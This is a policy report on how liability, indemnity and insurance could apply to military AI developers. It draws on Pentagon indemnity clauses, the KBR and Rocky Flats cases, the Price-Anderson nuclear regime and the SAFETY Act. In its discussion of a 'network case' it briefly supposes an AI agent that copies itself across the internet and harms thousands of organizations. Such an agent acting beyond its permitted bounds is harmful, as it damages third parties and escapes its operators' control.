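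No component reported paying a claim, but fifteen years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the promises cost nothing, because they cover rare events that could cost billions. The clauses need not state a maximum, so the government's potential liability is unlimited and nobody knows the total. Pentagon officials told GAO that they would pay a claim from available funds if they could, and would otherwise probably ask Congress for money. Claims can also arrive decades later. In 2023 a court ordered the government to reimburse companies for cleaning up pollution from Second World War aviation fuel contracts, although those contracts used a different indemnity authority.

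Records of indemnification are poor. Congress ended a requirement for annual reports in 1998, and the Pentagon keeps no central register. The Air Force could supply data only from 2014, and only the Navy could count classified requests. If the Pentagon indemnified an AI developer on a classified contract, the public would probably learn of it only if something went wrong.

Insurance is also becoming harder to buy. Defense contractors generally insure missiles, satellites and similar products in the aviation market, where about 25 companies share each large risk. In one policy that GAO examined, the shares ranged from 2 to 17.5 percent. The grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX, the pandemic and Russia's seizure of leased aircraft have driven some insurers out of the market and made others more cautious. Most insurers exclude nuclear risks, and many exclude war. They also do not expect to cover classified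 work, because they cannot see the information they need to assess it.

Two years before *Hencely*, insurers told GAO that they generally regarded government work as less risky than commercial work because the law shields contractors from liability. If they now expect more suits over work in war zones to succeed, they may raise prices or withdraw coverage, and more companies will ask for an indemnity.

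GAO's only recommendation concerned a team of insurance specialists at the Pentagon's Defense Contract Management Agency. The Navy, which receives most of the indemnity requests, does not use the team, and some officials at another agency had not heard of it. The Pentagon agreed to encourage contracting officers to consult it. This would help modestly with AI, because the specialists can check whether a developer could buy more insurance but probably not whether its tests were any good.

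### When misconduct costs a company its cover

The standard indemnity clauses exclude harm caused by "willful misconduct or lack of good faith". The exclusion covers only the conduct of senior people: directors, officers, and managers who run substantially all of the business, all the work at one plant, or a separate major operation. A team leader who hides a bad test result is probably too junior for the exclusion to apply.

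The two standard clauses also differ in what cover the company loses if its directors act in bad faith. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984) withdraws cover only for the government's own claims against the company and for damage to the company's property. The government must still cover claims by injured people, although the agency head could refuse to find a payment just and reasonable. The research clause withdraws all cover.

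In 2021 and 2022 the Navy received indemnity requests for Conventional Prompt Strike, a hypersonic missile program, and for carrying those missiles and Tomahawks on Virginia-class submarines. Worried that the standard wording did not hold contractors accountable enough, it negotiated tougher terms with three of the four companies involved. The following summary draws on GAO's comparison of the standard and modified clauses and its account of the deal with the fourth company.

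| Terms | Whose misconduct counts | Effect on the indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard clause, Public Law 85-804 | Principal officials | Lost for government claims and company property, kept for victims' claims |
| Standard research clause, section 3861 | Principal officials | Lost for everything |
| Navy's change to the Public Law 85-804 clause | Principal officials, plus "operating officials" who oversee or sign off on work | Lost for everything, including after intentional fraud |
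| Navy's addition to the research clause (Conventional Prompt Strike only) | Employees at any other level, including subcontractors' employees | Lost for everything that directly results |
| Separate deal with one submarine contractor | Operating officials | Company pays the first $1 million of each occurrence and everything above $1 billion, and the Navy pays the rest |

The last arrangement applies when the company's aviation insurance does not fully cover the loss, and it excludes misconduct by principal officials. It works like an insurance policy with a limit and a very small deductible. On a $300 million accident, a company whose managers had committed fraud would pay $1 million.

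Air Force lawyers disagreed with the Navy's approach. They told GAO that excluding misconduct by junior employees could undermine the purpose of an indemnity, because one dishonest worker could expose a company to a loss large enough to damage national security. This objection is reasonable if the exclusion covers every employee, but weaker if it covers only people who sign off on safety work, since the company chooses them and can supervise them.

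During the slow negotiations, a submarine contractor stopped ordering parts with long delivery times, which officials thought might add to future delays. The Navy had bargaining power because it was prepared to wait. A Pentagon that wants AI in the field within months may have less.

Even the Navy's toughest version does not exclude carelessness from coverage. A developer that skips a cheap test because it honestly believes its software is good enough may be negligent, but it has not acted in bad faith, so all of these clauses would still cover it. Most AI accidents will probably look more like this than like fraud.

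### KBR and the water plant at Qarmat Ali

The best-known fight over one of these indemnities began in 2003, when the Army Corps of Engineers hired the contractor KBR to restore Iraq's oil production. KBR could not buy adequate insurance for work that would start alongside the invasion, and the Secretary of the Army approved an indemnity under Public Law 85-804. One of the sites was the Qarmat Ali water plant near Basra, which pumped water to the oil fields to maintain pressure in the wells. Sodium dichromate, an anti-corrosion chemical that contains a carcinogenic form of chromium, lay scattered around the plant. National Guard soldiers from Oregon, Indiana and other states protected the workers there. The Pentagon's inspector general later reported that nearly 1,000 soldiers and civilian employees had been exposed.

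*Feres* stopped the soldiers from suing the Army, so they sued KBR, alleging that it had failed to protect or warn them. In 2012 a jury in Portland found the company negligent and awarded twelve Oregon soldiers about $85 million, most of it punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit threw out the verdict in 2015 because the Oregon court had no jurisdiction over KBR for events in Iraq. A separate suit in Texas failed because the plaintiffs could not prove that the chemical had caused their illnesses.

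Meanwhile KBR asked the Army to honor the indemnity, including for its legal costs, but the Corps of Engineers refused. KBR sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which dismissed the case on procedural grounds. It then went to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, a tribunal for disputes over military contracts. In 2014 the board sided with KBR on the main question, whether the indemnity covered the exposure. Oregon politicians had objected that taxpayers might end up paying damages meant to punish the company.

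Their worry had a basis in the standard clause, under which even deliberate misconduct by KBR's leaders would not have cancelled the indemnity for the soldiers' claims. But the clause can also be defended, because if the indemnity ended whenever a company behaved very badly, the victims of the worst misconduct would have to collect from the company's own assets.

KBR could not have been sure of being paid under the indemnity, and it faced years of litigation and bad publicity, so the case doesn't show that the indemnity made the company careless. It does show that an indemnity can leave both the injured and the contractor dissatisfied. The soldiers' verdict did not stand, and KBR had to fight its own customer for the protection it had bargained for. The Army reported no spending on indemnity claims between 2008 and 2022, yet KBR was demanding payment during those years. GAO's figure of no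 payments therefore leaves out claims that an agency resists.

### Would AI count?

No regulation defines an unusually hazardous risk. When Congress required a report on these risks in its defense act for 2022, it used a definition that lists burning, explosion, detonation, flight or surface impact, and the release of toxic or hazardous materials. The definition applies to particular programs, including hypersonic weapons, rocket propulsion and some classified work that insurers will not cover. It is not binding outside that report, but Navy officials told GAO that they now consider it.

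Software can direct things that burn or explode, so a contract could define the risk by the physical result. In the strike case, where the people in the vehicle die in an explosion, the contract could cover injury from a weapon aimed at a target that the software had misidentified. In the training case, the harm is a surface impact. Defining the risk this way stays close to what officials have approved before.

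The alternative is to define the risk by its cause, such as "incorrect or unexpected output of the model". This would cover practically everything that could go wrong with the product, and an official might well refuse to make the government pay for ordinary software defects. A list of specific malfunctions would be too narrow, because developers often discover how a model fails only after it has failed. An accident not on the list would lead to the sort of argument KBR had with the Army.

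The most useful precedent for AI may be the Pentagon's indemnity for airlines. The Congressional Record's *Contractual Actions, Calendar Year 1994 to Facilitate National Defense* (1996) lists the Pentagon's indemnities for 1995. Thirty-three came from the Navy, mainly for nuclear reactors and for Trident and Tomahawk missiles. The Air Force covered 29 airlines, including Delta and Federal Express, that carry troops and cargo for the military in emergencies. A passenger jet is an ordinary product, and the hazard came from flying it into a war, which the airlines' insurance excluded. A general-purpose AI model that the military connects to a targeting system is in a similar position.

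The Pentagon also explained why it trusted the airlines. All 29 were approved carriers and were therefore considered to have adequate safety programs, and the military had procedures for checking that they met its safety requirements. They had certified that they carried the minimum liability insurance, and they had to buy war-risk insurance from a government program where it was available. AI developers have no equivalent approval, so an official who wanted the same assurance would have to write the requirements first.

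Contractors told GAO they were unsure whether the Pentagon would indemnify emerging technologies and cybersecurity risks, and some wanted regulations to define which risks qualify. Officials preferred to keep their flexibility because a narrow definition might exclude a risk that deserved indemnity. That flexibility probably makes an AI indemnity legally possible, but it also means that a developer cannot predict whether it will get one, and that two parts of the Pentagon might treat the same model differently. One component also cannot approve an indemnity for another's contract. The Defense Logistics Agency encountered this limit when it tried to buy spare parts for nuclear-powered vessels under the Navy's approval, and it came to treat some of the parts as impossible to procure.

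The harder requirement to meet may be that liability could exceed the financial protection reasonably available. One of the largest AI developers could pay damages for a single vehicle accident from its own resources, and ordinary insurers understand vehicle accidents. The strike case comes closer to meeting this requirement, since war exclusions and secrecy may leave the developer without insurance, but the damages for a few deaths would probably still be limited. The network case fits best, because an agent that copies itself across the internet could harm thousands of organizations at once, and nobody can confidently estimate the probability or the cost. GAO describes unusually hazardous work in much the same way. Because the harm would come from a test, section 3861 might also apply.

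### Prototype agreements outside the standard rules

The Pentagon often buys new AI through other transaction agreements, which leave most terms to negotiation, as it did in its $200 million deal with OpenAI in June 2025. It is uncertain whether either indemnity authority covers these agreements, and the text of section 3861 is the bigger problem. The section applies to a "contract" for research or development, but the law that allows other transactions describes them as transactions "other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants". A cautious official would conclude that Congress meant the two to be separate. Section 3861 also refers to contracts of a "military department", meaning the Army, Navy or Air Force, and a Pentagon-wide AI office is not one. That wording may matter less in practice, because the Missile Defense Agency isn't a military department either and reported eleven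 approved requests under the section.

Public Law 85-804 also refers to contracts, but there is more room to argue that it covers other transaction agreements. The law is meant to let the government set aside ordinary contracting rules for the national defense, and an other transaction agreement is still a binding exchange of work for money. If the law excluded these agreements, the Pentagon could indemnify a conventional missile contract but not an experimental prototype, which may carry more unknown risk. However, indemnity is an exception to Congress's control over spending, and courts tend to read such exceptions narrowly. After *Hercules*, a judge is unlikely to fill the gap out of fairness.

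A developer could instead ask for a limited promise, such as an agreement that sets aside $20 million of existing funds for injury claims. This would be much less likely to violate the Anti-Deficiency Act than an unlimited promise, but $20 million would be far too little for the network case. Another option is to put the most dangerous work into a conventional contract, where an official can insert the standard clause.

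The worst choice would be to sign an agreement with a vague sentence about the government bearing the risk. If the official who signed for the government had no authority to make an unlimited promise, the developer would probably learn after the accident that it had no indemnity.

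## Nuclear technology: indemnity combined with pooled insurance and penalties

A military contractor that wants indemnity for an unusually hazardous risk must request it, and an official can refuse. For nuclear accidents, Congress wrote the protection into law with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which sets in advance who pays and up to what amount.

The Act contains two separate systems. Owners of commercial power reactors must buy insurance and share one another's losses. Companies that run nuclear sites for the Department of Energy, including the nuclear weapons laboratories, receive a government indemnity and face fines if they break safety rules. People who recommend the Act as a model for AI tend to be thinking of the power reactor system, but a company supplying the military more closely resembles an Energy Department contractor.

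### Why industry held back

Atomic energy began as a government monopoly. During the Second World War, the Army's bomb program recruited companies to build and run its plants, and it often promised to cover their losses because no insurer would. Congress let private companies own reactors in 1954, but many hesitated because one accident could produce claims larger than the company was worth.

Insurers also hesitated to cover reactors. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, list three obstacles: one accident could cause an enormous loss, insurers had no reliable way to predict it, and a handful of reactors would bring in too little premium to spread the risk. Insurers responded by forming pools in which each took a small share of the risk from every reactor. Together they could offer $60 million in coverage.

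In 1956, Charles Weaver, a Westinghouse vice president, told Congress that the government's indemnities for the company's naval reactor work depended on available funds, did not cover liability that arose after the work was finished, and left out Westinghouse's own suppliers. Ambrose Kelly, an insurance lawyer, added that the public was also poorly protected, since anyone hurt by a government plant could sue only under the Federal Tort Claims Act. Brown (2021) recounts this testimony in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*, a history written for a group of contractors.

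The 1957 law added $500 million of government indemnity to the $60 million of insurance and capped everyone's combined liability at the total, $560 million. A government study published that year estimated that the worst accident it considered would cause $7 billion in property damage, far more than the cap.

Congress left out the Defense Department's prime contractors because the committee in charge thought their situation needed separate study. A year later, Congress instead gave the Pentagon the discretionary authority in Public Law 85-804. Military suppliers have therefore never had an automatic nuclear indemnity like the one Energy Department contractors have.

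### How the reactor system pays

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current layers:

1. The owner of each reactor site must buy the most liability insurance available, now $500 million.
2. If damage to the public exceeds that, the owners of all 95 large reactors in the system pay equal shares of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums because the bill comes after the accident.
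3. A surcharge of up to 5 percent can raise the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor. That brings the total to about $16.3 billion, and the industry's liability stops there.

For accidents of three sizes, leaving aside legal costs, the loss would divide like this:

| Damage to the public | Insurers of the site | All 95 reactors together | Left to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | 0 | 0 |
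| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion, or about $47 million each | 0 |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion, or about $166 million each | $33.7 billion |

Victims of a large accident might have to wait for compensation. Operators don't have to pay more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full second layer would take more than six years.

If a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the president must send Congress a compensation plan within 90 days. Congress has committed to do whatever it considers necessary to provide full and prompt compensation, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), partly because of that commitment.

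For large reactors, the government's indemnity has effectively disappeared. Congress added the shared layer of coverage in 1975, when each reactor owed at most $5 million, and the government's share shrank as the industry's grew. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the eightieth large reactor in 1982, the two private layers together reached the old $560 million limit. Large reactors still have a liability cap, with compulsory insurance beneath it.

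Reactors below 100 megawatts still operate under an arrangement similar to the one from 1957. Their owners buy between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, and the government covers further damage up to $560 million. Under these rules, one policy of up to $74 million could cover a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors. The government thus takes on more of the risk for new, small designs than for large reactors, whose record is well known.

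### One source of payment, and a waiver nobody has used

Treaties that many other countries have joined direct all claims to the operator of the nuclear plant. American law lets victims sue anyone who may be liable under state law, but the same fund pays no matter who is found liable, an arrangement called "economic channeling". In 1957 the Senate gave the example of an airline whose badly maintained engine caused a plane to crash into a reactor. The fund would cover the airline's liability as well as the reactor owner's.

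Channeling would make it easier to identify who can pay in AI cases. In the network case, the hospital would know who could pay without first working out whether the developer's agent or the military's enclosure had failed. In the strike case, it would matter less which company's model was running that day.

Under a provision added in 1966, companies covered by the Act must waive most of their defenses after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", including the argument that they took reasonable care. Victims then only have to prove that the accident caused their harm. An extraordinary nuclear occurrence is a release that causes substantial damage beyond the site, and the federal agency in charge decides whether an accident qualifies.

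After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ruled that the accident did not qualify. According to Brown, this was the only such ruling as of 2021. An AI law with a similar trigger could therefore look generous to victims but rarely help them.

The rest of the system worked fairly smoothly after Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes insurance adjusters advancing living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom returned what they hadn't spent. Insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, and the total came to about $71 million, with $42 million for claims and $29 million for expenses. No American accident has reached the shared layer, so nobody knows how well it would work. In 2024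 Congress extended the authority to cover new reactors and contracts under the Act through the end of 2065.

### The Energy Department's contractors

Since 1988, Congress has required the Energy Department to indemnify its contractors for any work in the United States that could cause a nuclear incident. The limit is now $16.6 billion per incident. The department's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) explains that the indemnity also covers subcontractors, suppliers and anyone else held liable. It doesn't depend on available funds, because the Price-Anderson Act waives the Anti-Deficiency Act, the law that defeated Thompson's claim over Agent Orange.

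The contractor does not have to pay an initial share of losses itself or buy insurance. The indemnity applies even in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct. It excludes claims arising from an act of war, but not those arising from sabotage or terrorism. A military AI law that copied this exclusion could leave many of the most important cases uncovered.

The Department also reads the word "contract" broadly, to include almost any arrangement that directly benefits it. The Department would include the indemnity in an other transaction agreement that replaced a procurement contract. Military AI developers have no such assurance about their prototype agreements.

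The indemnity can also help a victim's suit succeed. Several thousand people sued the companies that had run Hanford, a plutonium production site in Washington State, over radioactive emissions that began in the 1940s. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the companies could not use the government contractor defense. The Supreme Court had created that defense partly to stop contractors from passing the cost of lawsuits on to the government, and the Ninth Circuit reasoned that the government was already paying under the Act. But plaintiffs still had to prove that the emissions had made them ill. Of the six whose claims went to trial first, two won a total of about $545,000.

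Other incidents have been expensive but not disastrous. In 2019 a subcontractor accidentally broke open a sealed radioactive source at the University of Washington. More than 200 researchers and staff had to move out, and the incident cost about $150 million.

### Penalties instead of repayment

In the mid-1980s, environmental groups and some members of Congress objected that the indemnity protected reckless contractors. They wanted the government to pay the victims and then recover the money from contractors that had been grossly negligent or worse. At a hearing in October 1985, an Energy Department official said the Department "would not object". Four months later it advised against the idea, warning that vague legal terms might drive contractors away.

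Contractors also argued that courts could not reliably tell one degree of negligence from another. The proposal failed in the House in 1987, by 193 votes to 226, and in the Senate the following March. Congress instead let the Department impose civil penalties of up to $100,000 a day on indemnified companies that broke its nuclear safety rules, and people who broke them knowingly and willfully could face criminal prosecution. The Department has since raised the maximum penalty for inflation. Nonprofit contractors pay no more in penalties than the fees they earn from the contract in a year.

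One advantage of fines over liability is that the government can impose them before anyone gets hurt. A contractor that breaks a rule without causing an accident pays no damages, but it may still be fined. At the original maximum, one violation lasting a year could cost the contractor $36.5 million.

However, fines work only if there are rules to enforce. The Department did not publish its enforcement procedures until 1993, five years after Congress authorized the penalties, and its radiation protection standards took effect in 1994. A similar penalty for military AI would have little effect without binding requirements for testing, monitoring or human approval.

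Later attempts to recover money from contractors were modest, but they failed. In the negotiations that led to the 2005 renewal, the House proposed letting the attorney general recover what the government had paid because of intentional misconduct by a company's managers. The 2001 version limited the amount to the company's profit on the contract. Congress dropped the provision from the final law.

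Contractors maintain that they need complete protection. Brown (2021), writing on behalf of an industry group, said the potential liability "is simply too great for most contractors". This claim was partly tested when the Price-Anderson Act lapsed between August 1987 and August 1988. The University of California signed new contracts to run the Los Alamos, Livermore and Berkeley laboratories with only the weaker indemnity under Public Law 85-804, and two other contractors also renewed without Price-Anderson cover. General Electric refused a contract on those terms. Some organizations will therefore accept less than complete protection, though none of these agreed to work with no protection at all.

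### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium triggers for nuclear warheads. Dow Chemical ran it for the government from the 1950s, and Rockwell International took over in 1975. Production stopped in 1989 after the FBI raided the plant. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes involving hazardous waste and water pollution and paid an $18.5 million fine.

Thousands of nearby landowners had sued both companies in 1990, alleging that plutonium from the plant had contaminated their property. A jury awarded them $554 million in February 2006, according to *Cook v. Rockwell International Corporation*, a page by their lawyers, Berger Montague. In 2008 the judge entered a larger judgment, which Claims Journal's *Former Rocky Flats Contractors Ordered to Pay $925 Million* (2008) breaks down as up to $725 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.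 Kirkland & Ellis' *Big Suits* (2008) noted that the Energy Department would have to pay under its indemnities. Congress had barred punitive damages in indemnified cases in 1988, but the ban did not apply to earlier events.

An appeals court overturned the judgment in 2010, but in 2015 it allowed the landowners to recover under Colorado nuisance law. The parties then settled for $375 million. Rockwell Automation reported in *Rocky Flats Case Settled* (2016) that Rockwell's share was $243.75 million, that the Department had authorized the settlement, and that the company expected reimbursement. Dow owed the remaining $131 million or so. Its spokeswoman had earlier said that judgments and legal costs would have "no financial impact on Dow", according to RT Specialty's *Appeals Court Backs Claim under State Law in Colorado's Rocky Flats Case*.

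The settlement did not reimburse Rockwell for its crimes, and some of the contamination dated from Dow's years. But Rockwell's conviction had no effect on its indemnity, and its criminal fine was about one-thirteenth of the sum the government indemnified. The fines introduced in 1988 came too late to affect most of what happened at the plant.

The case also weakens the claim that the Act compensates people promptly. The landowners waited 26 years for a settlement, because lawyers spent much of that time arguing about what counted as a nuclear incident. A clear source of funding does not ensure prompt payment if the law is unclear about which events it covers. Such disputes would be harder to resolve for AI, because a laboratory can measure plutonium in soil, but the military has been unable to say whether AI contributed to a particular strike.

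### When the United States takes the contractor's place

Under a separate 1984 law, anyone harmed by radiation because of a contractor's acts in the nuclear weapons testing program may sue only the United States. If someone sues the contractor, the attorney general certifies that the case concerns the testing program, and the United States replaces the contractor as defendant. The case then continues under the Federal Tort Claims Act, as if the contractor's workers had been federal employees.

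This protects the contractor as well as a full indemnity would, but it can defeat the victim's claim, because the new defendant has defenses that the company lacked. In 1987 the Ninth Circuit upheld the law and ruled against the people who had taken part in the tests. *Feres* barred the soldiers' claims, and the discretionary function exception protected the government's decisions about how to run the tests. That year, another appeals court used the same exception to overturn awards to people who had lived downwind of the Nevada test site.

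Congress eventually set up a separate program in 1990, which at first paid $50,000 to people who had lived downwind and developed certain cancers. Victims needed this second law because the first had left them suing a defendant they could hardly ever beat. A similar law for AI would do the same to the soldier's family in the training case. They could sue the vehicle maker today, but *Feres* would end the suit as soon as the United States replaced the company as defendant.

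### Trout's case for the nuclear model

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, regards the reactor system as a success that lawmakers should adapt for the most capable AI. Trout would make developers liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The definition might refer to the amount of damage, particular technical failures, or harm to critical infrastructure.

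Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and exclusive, so only the developer would owe damages. It would also be capped, and developers would have to buy insurance up to the cap.

Trout argues that a liability cap need not make developers careless, because bankruptcy already caps every company's liability. If a developer is worth $20 billion, a $100 billion cap with compulsory insurance makes five times as much money available to victims, and the premium makes the developer pay for more of the risk. Trout doubts that raising a cap far above a level such as $200 billion would make anyone more careful. It would probably just reduce AI development.

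Fukushima supports part of this argument. Japan sets no limit on nuclear operators' liability, but the government still had to step in financially after the 2011 disaster because the operator did not have enough money to cover what it owed.

Insurance would also correct what Trout calls a winner's curse, in which the developers that push ahead fastest are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger. If every developer had to pay a premium based on someone else's estimate of the risk, even an optimistic company would have to account for a possible accident now.

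Trout's most important claim is that insurers would act as a kind of regulator. In most markets, an insurer that pays for safety research helps its competitors as much as itself, and one that imposes strict rules loses customers. Nuclear insurers avoid both problems because they insure plants as a pool and the cover is compulsory. Because there have been too few accidents to calculate prices from past claims, they have to study how accidents might happen and send engineers to inspect plants.

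Trout also points to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. A mutual insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to belong to the institute. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout thinks this kind of oversight could complement AI regulation but could not replace it.

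### The subsidy

Critics call the cap a hidden subsidy because reactor owners do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents, which makes nuclear electricity look cheaper than it is. Supporters reply that the public gets an assured source of compensation at little cost to the taxpayer, which has been true so far.

Estimates of the subsidy's size vary widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell calculated in 1990 that the cap was worth about $60 million a year per reactor before 1982, and about $22 million after Congress raised it in 1988. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the annual subsidy per reactor at about $600,000.

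A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. If a severe accident would cause $100 billion of damage above the cap and has a one in 100,000 chance of happening per reactor per year, the protection is worth $1 million a year to each reactor. At a chance of one in 10,000, it is worth $10 million. The United States has had no such accident, so its record is not enough to tell which figure is closer.

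For AI, there is not even a rough estimate of the probability of catastrophe. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem unclear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that insurers and victims may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". A legislature that capped AI liability would therefore not know the value of the protection it was granting.

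The Energy Department denies that indemnifying its own contractors is a subsidy. Without the indemnity, it argues, it would have to reimburse them for insurance and probably for some of the damages. Insurers estimated in 1998 that at most $200 million of cover would cost $500,000 to $2 million a year per contractor, which would have come to $30 million to $120 million a year for the 60 prime contractors. The Department says it has paid less than that in claims. This is a good argument that the indemnity costs the government little, but it doesn't show whether contractors would be more careful if they had something to lose.

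### Did liability make reactors safer?

The argument that this system deters carelessness is weak in places, because damages alone hardly distinguish careless owners from careful ones. If a reactor causes $5 billion of damage, its owner pays the same $47 million per reactor as every other owner. Insurance also costs little, averaging about $1.5 million a year per site. Owners do have some reason to watch each other, since all of them would have to pay for one company's mistake.

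Reactor owners have a stronger incentive to prevent accidents outside the Act, because a serious accident means losing an extremely expensive plant. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what insurers paid on claims and litigation. The mutual insurer that covers members' own property damage requires them to join the inspection institute, while a separate pool insures injuries to the public. An AI developer whose model misidentifies a truck loses no comparable asset and can keep using the model, so it lacks one of the main reasons that nuclear companies accept inspection.

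The timing also suggests that insurance was not the main cause of the improvement. The Act had been in force for more than 21 years when the Three Mile Island accident happened. The industry founded its inspection institute after that accident, when it faced public pressure and a regulator that could shut plants down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required later improvements in security and emergency planning after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the Fukushima disaster. Trout acknowledges that peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation were important. Nobody can neatly separate these influences from the insurers' inspections, but the nuclear record contains no example of insurance working without them.

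Trout's proposal also changes who is liable. The nuclear system collects from reactor owners, but its fund also covers the companies that design and supply reactors. An AI developer is more like a supplier, and the military unit is more like the plant's operator. Copying the Act exactly would therefore protect the developer and charge the military. Trout avoids this by making the developer liable, which would preserve its incentive to build safeguards but remove the protection that reassured Westinghouse and General Electric.

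Sharing losses would also be harder because there are so few AI developers. Ninety-five reactors can raise $15 billion at $158 million each, but five AI developers would have to promise $3 billion each to raise the same amount. An accident at one might also damage confidence in all of them just as the payments came due.

The biggest gap is in secret and government work. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers commercial reactors, has routinely declined to insure the Energy Department's contractors. It said it would not cover existing sites because of their history of lawsuits, their mix of civilian and defense work, and contamination of unknown extent. The private inspectors Trout relies on are therefore missing from the part of the nuclear industry that most resembles military AI. At the weapons sites, the Department has to write the safety rules, inspect the work and impose the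 fines itself. Because the Department also sets the production schedules, its enforcement office is separate from the programs that run the sites. The Pentagon would need a similarly independent office for AI, whose staff had access to classified systems and could judge a model's test results.

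## Anti-terrorism technology: protection granted after a safety review

The Energy Department indemnifies its nuclear contractors automatically and fines the ones that break its rules. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002 (Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies), by contrast, a company can limit its liability for an anti-terrorism product only after the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has reviewed the technology.

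Congress passed the SAFETY Act in response to the September 11 attacks. A company that sold a stadium a $50,000 scanner could face claims from thousands of spectators if an attacker got past it, and might therefore decide not to sell scanners. The Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) describe the Act's purpose as ensuring that the threat of liability does not deter companies from selling technology that could save lives.

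The Act works as a liability cap or an immunity, not as an indemnity, so it pays nobody.

### What a company submits

A company can start with an informal review, which Department of Homeland Security (DHS) staff try to finish within 21 days. The full application describes the technology, the evidence that it works, and the company's liability insurance, including limits, exclusions and price. According to the DHS *FAQs*, an application for a detector should include figures such as detection and false-alarm rates, measured in a realistic environment, which means outdoors for a sensor meant for outdoor use.

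DHS takes up to 30 days to check that the application is complete and 90 more to decide, and it can add 45 days without giving a reason. Even with the extension, this is faster than the Air Force's reviews of indemnity requests. The applicant has no right of appeal.

The U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023) lists seven criteria for approval. Three concern whether the technology works, based on earlier government use or proven effectiveness, whatever scientific studies are feasible, and usefulness against terrorism. The other four are whether the product is ready to deploy, the size of the seller's potential liability, whether the seller would hold the product back without protection, and the danger to the public without it. DHS added an eighth, whether federal, state or local officials consider the technology appropriate. An applicant does not have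 to meet them all. DHS can weigh the urgency of a threat when deciding whether to wait for more studies, so a product with modest evidence could win approval in an emergency.

### Designation and Certification

The basic level of approval is Designation. Once a technology has it, victims of a terrorist attack must bring any claim over the technology's performance in federal court. They cannot collect punitive damages, and the court deducts insurance payments and government benefits from their awards. They can recover for pain and suffering only if they were physically hurt, and only in proportion to the seller's share of responsibility. DHS also reads the Act as allowing suits only against the seller, which protects the seller's suppliers and customers.

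The most important protection is a cap on the seller's total liability, equal to the insurance that DHS requires it to carry. If an attack causes $400 million of harm and DHS required $50 million of insurance, the insurer pays at most $50 million. The victims and their insurers bear the other $350 million, even if a court finds the seller careless.

DHS can't require more insurance than the market reasonably offers, or so much that the premiums would unreasonably distort the product's price. It can let a seller self-insure, but it can't require this when no suitable policy exists. The liability cap is therefore likely to be lowest for the risks that insurers understand least. An AI developer whose product no insurer would cover could have a cap close to zero.

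The higher level is Certification. The seller supplies safety and hazard analyses, and DHS reviews the design to decide whether the technology will perform as intended, conforms to the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. Certification creates a presumption that the seller is entitled to the government contractor defense, which can defeat the claim entirely. The presumption applies even if the buyer was a private company. The specifications can also be the seller's own, whereas *Boyle* requires specifications that the government approved.

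A plaintiff can overcome the presumption only by proving fraud or willful misconduct in the information the seller gave DHS. The 2006 regulations made this harder by requiring clear and convincing evidence of a deliberate intent to deceive. The Act is more lenient to sellers than *Boyle*'s warning condition. A seller that learns of a flaw after Certification and says nothing seems to keep the presumption, because only deceit during the application counts.

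Later court decisions might not narrow this protection either. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015), DHS believes that Congress fixed the defense as it stood in 2002. If judges agree, plaintiffs suing over a certified product could not rely on any part of *Hencely* that narrows the defense.

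### What DHS has approved

DHS approved six technologies in the first 16 months of the SAFETY Act program, then 68 more in the next 14. HSToday, a homeland security news site, put the total above 1,000 after 15 years. DHS approved another 75 in 2025, according to UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate*. *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* (Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson, 2026) mentions "thousands", which is probably too high.

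The program covers many products and services that most people wouldn't call technology. The listings on the Department of Homeland Security's *Designations* page include approvals from the second half of 2026 for palisade fencing, unarmed event staff, an X-ray scanner for vehicles and the whole security program at a Chicago baseball stadium.

At least three companies have announced Designations for products that use AI. Dedrone received one in 2024 for its sensors and DedroneTracker.AI, which it uses to track drones (*Department of Homeland Security Awards Dedrone With SAFETY Act Designation Status* (2024)). Omnilert received one for software that looks for guns in camera footage (*Omnilert’s AI Gun Detection Receives SAFETY Act Designation* (2025)), and Evolv received one for its bag scanner (SecurityInfoWatch, *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express*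 (2026)). Like some military AI, these products pick out threats in sensor data and leave people to respond.

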